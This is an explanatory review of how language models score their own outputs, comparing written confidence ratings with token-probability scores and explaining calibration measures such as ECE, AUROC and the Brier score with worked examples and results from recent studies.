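# How reliably language models score their own outputs: written ratings and token probabilities

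## Two ways for a model to score its own work, and how scores are judged

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time, after training on a large amount of text. In self-evaluation, the model judges its own outputs. People use these judgments to pick one of several answers, to decide which answers a person should check, or to steer a guided search, which generates several partial solutions and continues from those that score well. Each use needs a number for every candidate, which may be a full answer or a single step compared with alternative steps. That number can come from the text the model writes or from the probabilities it uses to generate text, and the two methods can give conflicting results for the same candidate.

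### One subtraction, two numbers

Take 952 − 55. Suppose a model has begun by subtracting a round number, 952 − 60 = 892, and then produces two candidates for the next step:

- 60 was 5 too many, so add 5 back: 892 + 5 = 897.
- 5 is still left over, so subtract it: 892 − 5 = 887.

The first is right, and the second contains a common mistake. In this invented but typical example, we ask the model to rate each step from 1 to 10, and it writes 8 both times. We then show it each step again and ask whether the step is correct, Yes or No. Instead of using its reply, we look at the probability it gives to "Yes" as the first word, which is 0.91 for the right step and 0.73 for the wrong one. A probability of 0.73 is far too high for wrong arithmetic, but the probabilities still rank the right step above the wrong one, while the ratings were identical.

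Both numbers come out of the same machinery. Models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Before each new token the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw value that can be any positive or negative number. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

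Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Yes" has a logit of 12.3, "No" has 10.0 and all other tokens have far lower logits, the odds of "Yes" against "No" are $e^{2.3}$, about 10 to 1, and the probability of "Yes" is 0.91. With a gap of 1.0, the probability is 0.73, as for the wrong step.

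The program then chooses one token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The written rating loses information here because it includes only the chosen token, not the probabilities. When the model wrote its 8 for the right step, the probabilities may have been 0.5 for "8", 0.4 for "9" and 0.1 for "7". For the wrong step, they may have been 0.5 for "8", 0.1 for "9" and 0.4 for "7". Greedy decoding prints an 8 in both cases. Sampling might print a 9 for either step on one run and a 7 on the next.

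A stated rating is generated text, like any other sentence the model writes. A token score is a number computed from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. It can use the probability of the candidate's own tokens, of a verdict such as "Yes", or of every possible rating. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, shows these options with the same subtraction. GPT-3 answers 897, and its confidence can be a written "61%", the log-probability of the answer itself, or the log-probability of the word "True" placed after the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used lettered options for the verdict, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and named the resulting score P(True).

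Anyone who can prompt a model can collect stated ratings, but a token score requires the model's token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

### Seven out of ten is not seventy percent

A token score is based on the probability of a token, so a model that puts 0.91 on "Yes" is not necessarily right 91% of the time. A stated rating is even further from a probability of being correct. If a model is asked to rate the quality of a step, a 7 might mean that the step is correct but clumsy, or promising but unfinished, and need not mean that it has a 70% chance of being correct.

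Rescaling a rating to the range from 0 to 1 does not by itself make it a measure of confidence, and there is more than one way to do it. Dividing by ten turns a 7 into 0.70, while stretching a scale of 1 to 10 linearly onto the range from 0 to 1 turns it into 0.67. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, used the linear stretch, but their prompt told the model that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty. Their rescaled numbers therefore at least answered a question about confidence, which a plain quality rating does not.

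The sound way to turn a quality rating into a probability is to collect steps the model has rated and count how many at each rating are correct. If 110 of the 200 steps rated 7 are correct, then a 7 from this model, on this kind of problem and under this prompt, corresponds to a probability of 0.55. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes several standard methods for such a mapping. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct cases in its bin, as in the example above. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. Without a mapping of this kind, one can't say whether a quality rating is calibrated, but one can still check whether better steps get higher ratings.

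### Four measures

Suppose there are $n$ candidates. Let $s_i$ be the score of candidate $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

**Calibration** is agreement between scores, read as probabilities, and the share of candidates that are correct. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. As a formula, for every value $p$ that the score can take,

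$$P(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p$$

**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, condenses the departures from this ideal into one number. Sort the candidates into $M$ bins by score. In each bin compare the average score with the share correct, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of candidates in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their mean score. The best possible value is zero.

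**AUROC** ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that traces how many correct and how many wrong candidates pass as one lowers a threshold. There is an easier way to think about it. Form every possible pair of one correct and one wrong candidate. A pair earns 1 point if the correct one scores higher, half a point if the scores tie, and nothing otherwise. AUROC is the average:

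$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}} \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \Bigr)$$

with $n_{+}$ correct and $n_{-}$ wrong candidates. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Statisticians knew the same quantity earlier as the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, as Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, point out.

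The half point for a tie is what a coin toss between the two candidates would score on average. In the subtraction example, the two 8s get half a point, while 0.91 against 0.73 gets a full point. Ties are common with stated ratings. Dai and Wang asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers.

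**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and scoring every candidate 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Squaring the error rewards reporting the true probability. If a candidate is correct with probability $q$ and the score is $s$, the expected penalty is $q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2$. Its slope in $s$ is $2(s-q)$, so the penalty is smallest at exactly $s = q$. Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, count it as an advantage over ECE, which anyone can push toward zero by giving every answer the overall accuracy as its score.

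### Two scorers and a hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Scorer A gives every answer 0.80. Scorer B gives each correct answer 0.99 and each wrong answer 0.95.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the 80 correct answers | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Score for the 20 wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins (lower is better) | 0 | 0.182 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.181 |
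| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

For A, all the answers fall in one bin, with a mean score of 0.80 and 80% correct, so the gap is zero. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. All 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

B's scores also all fall into the 0.9 to 1 bin. Their mean is 0.982, but only 80% of the answers are correct, so the calibration error is 0.182. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.95², or 0.181, nearly all of it from the 20 wrong answers that received 0.95. But the correct answer scores higher in all 1,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

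A has better calibration and a better Brier score than B, but it ranks no answer above any other, so it can't be used to pick out the correct ones. With B, keeping only the answers that score above 0.97 retains all 80 correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scorer A as a degenerate case, perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE because of this problem. The Brier score is questioned less often, but it fails here too, even though it is a proper scoring rule. A proper rule rewards each forecaster for reporting its information as accurately as possible, but it does not guarantee that the better-informed forecaster will score better. B can therefore score worse than A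 because it has complete information but reports it badly.

B's ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, instead of bins of equal width. With equal-count bins, B's wrong answers fill two bins with a gap of 0.95 and its correct answers fill eight with a gap of 0.01, so its ECE is 0.198. All of A's scores tie, so which of its answers share a bin is arbitrary. If the program breaks ties by file order and the correct answers come first in the file, A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.32. Anyone comparing ECE figures from two papers should first check how each one binned its predictions, particularly for stated ratings, where ties are common.

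### Taking the Brier score apart

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score that accounts for the odd result above. Group the candidates by score, so that group $g$ contains the $n_g$ candidates with score $s_g$. Let $\bar y_g$ be the share correct in the group and $\bar y$ the share correct overall. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_g n_g (s_g - \bar y_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_g n_g (\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y (1 - \bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

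Reliability is calibration error with squares in place of absolute values, and lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the share of correct candidates differs between groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of candidates that are correct, so no scorer can change it. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both scorers.

A has one group, whose share correct equals the overall share. Its reliability error and resolution are both 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.16. B has two groups, one entirely correct and one entirely wrong. Its resolution is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, the maximum possible, which cancels the uncertainty. B's Brier score therefore equals its reliability error, 0.181.

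B's reliability error is less serious than A's defect because a mapping can remove it. Mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0 reduces B's Brier score and ECE to zero. No mapping can improve A, since any function of a constant is another constant. The mapping must be fine enough to separate B's two scores. Histogram binning with ten equal-width bins would put 0.95 and 0.99 in the same bin and assign both the value 0.80, giving B the same constant score as A.

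Coarse bins can make Murphy's decomposition inaccurate in the same way. Over those ten bins, B's resolution is zero, and the three terms add up to 0.193, which is not its Brier score. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, note that the binned version of Murphy's formula holds only up to the variation inside each bin. That variation is usually small, but all the information in B's scores lies in differences within a narrow band near the top, so the binned resolution misses it.

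Resolution has a limitation too, because it doesn't depend on whether correct or wrong answers get the higher scores. If we swap B's two values, so that wrong answers get 0.99 and correct ones 0.95, resolution stays at 0.16, although the scorer now ranks every wrong answer above every correct one and its AUROC is 0. Its ECE over ten equal bins even improves, from 0.182 to 0.158.

Real scorers do resemble A and B. Alves and Vermeersch had a small open model, with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage that contains the answer. It got 81% right, close to the 80% in the example. When the model wrote a confidence along with its answer, it used only 8 distinct values. Like scorer A's, these stated scores had a low ECE, at 0.07, but told right answers from wrong ones poorly, with a resolution of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.57. They also trained a simple classifier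 on the model's internal state to predict whether an answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.88, but its ECE was 0.22, three times as high, and its Brier score of 0.16 was no better than a constant score would get. Platt scaling lowered its ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, the best of the eight methods they tested, and did not change its AUROC. These results come from one small model and mostly one dataset, so the size of the gap may not carry over to stronger models. The AUROC will stay the same after Platt scaling for any model, because the rescaling preserves the order of the scores.

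*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of four models had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. Isotonic regression lowered this to between 0.005 and 0.032. However, the raw ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60, and the regression did not improve that separation.

A nearly constant confidence score does not always get the better Brier score. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, largely because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. But agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032. This gain in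 resolution was much larger than the loss in reliability, so agreement had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

Researchers disagree about which measure should come first, and the answer depends on how the scores will be used. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because its confidence signals have no shared scale on which calibration would be meaningful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it cannot show whether the score values themselves are meaningful. Their objection holds when a system acts on any answer with, for example, a 95% chance of being correct, since that rule needs scores that can be read as probabilities. Picking the best of several candidates requires only that the scores put them in the right order.

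Even as a measure of ordering, AUROC can hide differences at the top of the ranking, because it averages over all pairs. Alves and Vermeersch also trained three classifiers that used only the text of the question, passage and answer. All three had an AUROC of 0.80, but the largest shares of answers they could accept while keeping 95% of the accepted answers correct were 9%, 18% and 23%.

### Consistency

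The measures so far take each candidate's score as fixed. Consistency is the degree to which a scorer gives the same candidate the same score when only the sampling or the wording of the request changes. For sampling, the natural check is to score each candidate $K$ times and compute the spread:

$$\mathrm{spread}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(s_{ik} - \bar s_i\bigr)^2}$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is the score of candidate $i$ on run $k$, and $\bar s_i$ is that candidate's mean score over the runs. A scorer is consistent if its spread, averaged over candidates, is small. The probability of "Yes" read directly after a fixed prompt has a spread close to zero because nothing is sampled, whereas a sampled rating can change from run to run. Greedy decoding also makes the rating repeatable, but only because it always picks the most probable token, even when another is almost as probable.

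Two differently worded requests for a score may use different scales, so comparing the raw numbers makes little sense. Ghosh and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the candidates in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and through a choice between answering and passing. Before running the study, they set a minimum acceptable correlation of 0.60. The three correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

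Those figures are very low, partly because of ties. On the numerical scale, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, and scores that vary so little cannot correlate strongly with anything. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

Consistency is no evidence of quality either. Scorer A is perfectly consistent, and so is a model that rates every step 8.

Token scores are repeatable under one prompt but can change greatly under another. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, for five models on four sets of questions. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which avoids penalizing long answers. The mean score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the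 answers also changed, and a calibration mapping fitted under one prompt did not transfer to the other.

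## Asking the model to write down a number

Researchers collect a stated rating by showing the model a candidate output, asking for a number and extracting that number from the reply. They differ in how they word the request, which scale they use and how they read the reply, and each choice can change the result.

### Wording the request

A rating can measure a candidate's quality, its correctness or its chance of leading to the right final answer, and these can differ widely for an intermediate step. Suppose a model working on 952 − 55 adds 3 to both numbers and writes 955 − 58. The step is correct, because the difference is still 897, but it makes the subtraction no easier. It deserves a 10 for correctness and perhaps a 3 for quality, while its chance of leading to 897 depends on how well the model subtracts. For full answers, most researchers ask the model how likely the answer is to be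 correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) also asked models how confident they were of solving a problem they had not yet attempted. That rating is the same for every answer to the problem, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Most requests also explain what the numbers mean. Dai and Wang label only the ends of the scale. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and tells the model that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* instead gives the model ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a different tenth of the probability range.

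The model can give its rating in the same reply as the answer or in a separate call. A rating in the same reply takes almost no extra computation, but it covers only the answer the model has just written. A separate call can rate any candidate, including a step from an earlier branch of a search. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried both methods on 99 general-knowledge questions. They call the rating from the separate call P(True), although it is a number the model writes and not a token probability. DeepSeek Flash had an ECE of 0.03 in the same reply and 0.13 in the separate call, where its ratings averaged only 0.78 although 91% of its answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 5's ECE rose less, from 0.05 to 0.07. AUROC was above 0.9 for both models with both methods. Each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers,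 so the small differences in AUROC between the methods could be chance.

Models write from left to right, so a rating can draw on written reasoning only if the reasoning comes first. For math problems, Dai and Wang have the model write its solution, then the final answer, then the rating. Reasoning models work through a problem before they reply. ffrench-Constant and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 reasoned. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high effort. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%, so the gain over low effort probably came mostly from better ratings.

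A program then has to find the number in the reply. In a pilot where Dai and Wang did not require a whole number, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90". In the main experiment they excluded replies in the wrong format. Excluding replies makes a model look better than it is if it refuses mainly on hard questions, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal or unreadable reply as a random guess with 25% confidence. This affected 18.7% of GPT-5 Nano's replies. Many refusals in the study were for copyright reasons, on questions about the exact words of a book. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports the share of readable ratings separately from their calibration, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

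Grading also introduces errors. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic comparison with the answer key had marked wrong, and found that seven were correct. When a confident correct answer is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident. Because they checked only the answers marked wrong, their corrections could only raise the measured accuracy.

### Clustering on round numbers

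Dai and Wang put 3,136 questions to each of six models: 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, 1,319 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. They used greedy decoding and a scale from 0 to 100. Each model gave one rating far more often than any other:

| Model | Most common rating | Share of replies | Correct at that rating | Distinct ratings used | Reported AUROC |
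|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 21 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 19 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 15 | 0.74 |

Each of the six models was overconfident by 10 to 29 percentage points at the number it wrote most often. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100, it was wrong about one time in five.

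Dai and Wang conclude from the AUROC figures that a coarse ranking survives the clustering. For Gemini, though, the AUROC conflicts with their other results. On MMLU it gave 100 to 66.1% of its answers. Of these 83% were correct, barely more than the 82% of all its answers. It follows that 67% of its correct answers and 62% of its wrong answers received the top rating. No correct answer can outscore a wrong answer rated 100, and the best it can do is tie, for half a point. Even if all the other ratings were in perfect order, AUROC could be at most

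$$1 - 0.62 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.67 \times 0.62 \approx 0.59$$

The same calculation gives at most 0.64 on either of the other two datasets, well below the reported average of 0.79. Qwen3-30B has the same problem: its reported average is 0.74, but the calculation gives at most about 0.71 on any dataset. Giving tied pairs a full point instead of half could produce such high figures. The other four models' AUROCs do not conflict with the rest of their results in this way, and Meyer and colleagues also found that two recent models ordered answers well. So clustered ratings can still rank answers, but a model that writes 100 two-thirds of the time leaves most of its answers tied.

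Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to the frequency of round numbers in training text. In two open models, they found that multiples of five held more than 90% of the probability among the leading candidates for the rating. This confirms that the preference is strong but does not show what causes it. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes similar bunching when models score texts on numerical scales for political science research, so the pattern is not limited to confidence ratings.

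### Other scales, and the case for 0 to 20

Dai and Wang also gave the models unusual ranges, and the ratings adapted only partly. About 21% of the numbers on the 0–100 scale are multiples of five, but they made up 89% to 97% of the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 73, the share was still 71% to 83%. On a scale from 3 to 38, it fell to between 58% and 68%, but 9% to 21% of the ratings were now clearly outside the permitted range. Even changing the range from 0–100 to 0–97 reduced the share slightly.

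Raising the bottom of the scale to 60, so that 60 out of 100 meant no confidence at all, did not spread the ratings out. The models still gave ratings near the top, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered little more than one point of the 40 available.

Among the scales that start at zero, Dai and Wang recommend 0–20 over 0–5, 0–10, 0–50 and 0–100. They base this on two measures from signal detection theory, $d'$ and meta-$d'$. In psychology, $d'$ usually measures how well a person's answers distinguish two kinds of stimulus, such as a tone and silence. Meta-$d'$ is the value of $d'$ that would account for the person's confidence ratings. The ratio meta-$d'$/$d'$ therefore estimates how much of the information behind the answers the ratings also reflect.

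Dai and Wang define the two measures as

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H_1) - \Phi^{-1}(F_1), \qquad \text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H_2) - \Phi^{-1}(F_2)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In both formulas $H$ is the share of correct answers rated above a threshold, and $F$ is the share of wrong answers rated above it. Both measures therefore come from the confidence ratings and differ only in the threshold. Their ratio compares two cut-offs on the same ratings, and it equals 1 whenever the cut-offs coincide, however poor the ratings are. Dai and Wang use thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 for meta-$d'$ but give no value for the other threshold. The higher ratio for 0–20, on average 0.82 against 0.76 for 0–100, is therefore hard to interpret.

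Meta-$d'$ alone still measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones at one cut-off. It is also highest for the 0–20 scale, at 1.59 against 1.51 for 0–100. But with a cut-off of 0.9, only the top rating counts as high confidence on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, while ten ratings do on the 0–100 scale. Part of the difference between scales may therefore come from where the cut-off falls.

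The calibration results also give only weak support for recommending a 0–20 scale. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, ECE with equal-width bins fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on 0–20. With equal-count bins the improvement almost disappeared, from 0.051 to 0.048. LLaMA-4-Maverick showed the same pattern. AUROC would show whether the ordering improves, but Dai and Wang report it only for 0–100. Some of their results also look odd. GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the grade-school problems, which is low for such a model, and its gain from the 0–20 scale was exactly 0.03 at three sampling settings and under three prompts. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but this study does not establish that it is better than 0–100.

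For models grading other texts, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ratings from six models and twelve people and found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5. This differs from the scale recommended for separating correct answers from wrong ones, but the recommendations do not conflict, because matching human graders is a different goal.

Ratings on different scales are not interchangeable, even after rescaling. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it included negative numbers, moved the rescaled score by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of the texts between the low, middle and high thirds. Some movement is unavoidable, because a three-point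 scale cannot express a score of 0.7. A detailed scoring guide did not reduce the effect.

### Frontier models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, with three runs each. Fifty questions required spatial reasoning and fifty required precise calculation. Another fifty asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The last fifty were practically unanswerable, such as one about the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

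Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and its ratings fell mostly near 25 or between 80 and 100. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and was more accurate where its ratings were higher, so models don't always cluster their ratings at the top.

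Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence. This comparison puts models of middling accuracy at a disadvantage. A fairer baseline, from Murphy's decomposition, is a constant rating equal to the model's own accuracy $a$. Its Brier score is $a(1-a)$, which is highest when half the answers are right. Claude Opus 4.1, with 67.3% correct, would score 0.220 with that rating. Its actual score of 0.191 is worse than the random guesser's but better than the constant rating's, so its ratings were informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored 0.247 with a constant rating, far better than its actual 0.367.

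Of the two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6's ratings improved on a constant rating by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.040. A constant rating would score lower for Gemini (0.143) than for Claude (0.182) because Gemini answered more questions correctly.

The mix of questions makes such improvements easier. Nearly all the models did well on the calculations, and nobody can work out the color of the kiosk. A model can therefore score well by giving high ratings on calculations and low ratings on unanswerable questions, even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones within either kind. It needs that ability to choose among several answers to the same question.

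### Written confidence and internal signals

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict something about the output, such as whether an answer is correct. If the probe predicts this better than the model's written rating does, the model has computed useful information that the rating does not reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found such a gap in the small model Gemma 3 4B, where written confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 and a probe had 0.81.

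Miao and Ungar's explanation, based on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, is that a model has information about how likely it is to succeed but fails to use it when it writes the rating. They fitted one probe to the model's activations to predict how often it solves a given problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it writes. Both probes worked, but their weights defined almost perpendicular directions in the space of activations. The cosine between them, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in the model they analyzed most closely. They then adjusted the activations during generation so that the written confidence would match the first probe's prediction. On competition math problems, this reduced the ECE of Mistral 7B from 0.35 to 0.03 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.36 to 0.11.

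The adjustment clearly works, but the explanation is less certain. Miao and Ungar read the activations before the model has written anything, so their probe estimates how hard the problem is for the model rather than whether a particular answer is right. A cosine near zero also doesn't prove that the two signals are unrelated. Two perpendicular probes can still give correlated predictions, because activations vary much more in some directions than others.

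They also report that the two directions oppose each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63, when the model has to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But they prompt the model to give the rating before the solution, and they take the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

A probe may also learn something simpler than it seems to. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers to a question would disagree, and compared them with a classifier that used only the words of the question. On factual questions, the classifier did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases at the earliest layer where the probe worked, so the probe may have picked up only the topic or wording. On GSM8K, however, the probe did better in all four cases, so for multi-step problems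 the activations seem to hold information beyond the wording.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on intermediate steps. Probes could detect that a model was continuing from a corrupted step when its stated confidence did not reflect the problem. The paper describes stated confidence as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible, rather than a graded assessment of the steps behind it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence in wrong answers to a small set of model components and shows that intervening on them improves calibration.

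Researchers also disagree about what the written number represents. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B. They copied the activations at the line break after one answer into the same position for another question. Activations from a low-confidence case lowered the rating, although the second question and its answer stayed the same. The model had therefore computed something that affects the rating before it reached the request for one. This stored information predicted the rating better than the answer's token probabilities alone did. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as a sophisticated self-evaluation.

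A later paper by the same first author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), casts doubt on that reading. Kumaran had models answer a question, rate their confidence and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13 for verbal ratings and 0.20 for numerical ones. Kumaran then removed the part of the verbal ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, but was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The extra information in a rating may therefore reflect how firmly the model will stand by its answer, right or wrong, in which case confident mistakes will receive high ratings even if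 the model is asked repeatedly.

### Rating the same candidate again

When sampling is on, a model can judge the same text differently each time it gets the same request. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge the same texts three times under identical settings. They measured agreement across the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, with 0.8 a common standard for good agreement. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they compared two conversations, the highest alpha was 0.56, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On ratings from 1 to 5, agreement depended on what the models were rating and was very low for fluency.

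Greedy decoding removes this variation but does not make the judgments more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen3's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was 79.2% with greedy decoding, 79.4% for a typical sampled run, and 80.6% for the majority verdict of three sampled runs. The DeepSeek model scored 69.3%, 69.8% and 72.3%, respectively.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of answers that were deliberately close in quality, repeating each judgment 50 times. When asked which answer was better, the judges disagreed with their own most common verdict in about 14% of runs, and in more than 20% of runs for 8 of the 29 pairs. Matching the 50-run verdict with 95% probability took a majority vote of 11 runs on average. The judges also rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, but these ratings barely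 distinguished the two sets of answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4.

When candidates are compared side by side, their order also affects the result. GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer in 21 of the 29 pairs. Rating each candidate in its own call avoids this problem, but the prompt's wording still matters. When Yagubyan tested a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases.

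Evidence is mixed on how much the wording of a request affects models' ratings of their own answers. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed the request in two ways, by paraphrasing it and by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. For Claude Sonnet 5, part of this may be sampling noise, because they could not set its temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, and did not repeat the original request for comparison. *Look It Up* (2025) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the ratings that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave under two very similar wordings.

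Larger changes to the request have larger effects, at least in small models. Ghosh and colleagues tried three formats on Qwen2.5 models and got almost unrelated rankings. In one format, the model could either pass for 0 points or answer, scoring 1 if right and −2 if wrong. Answering gains points on average when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models gave more stable ratings across different requests.

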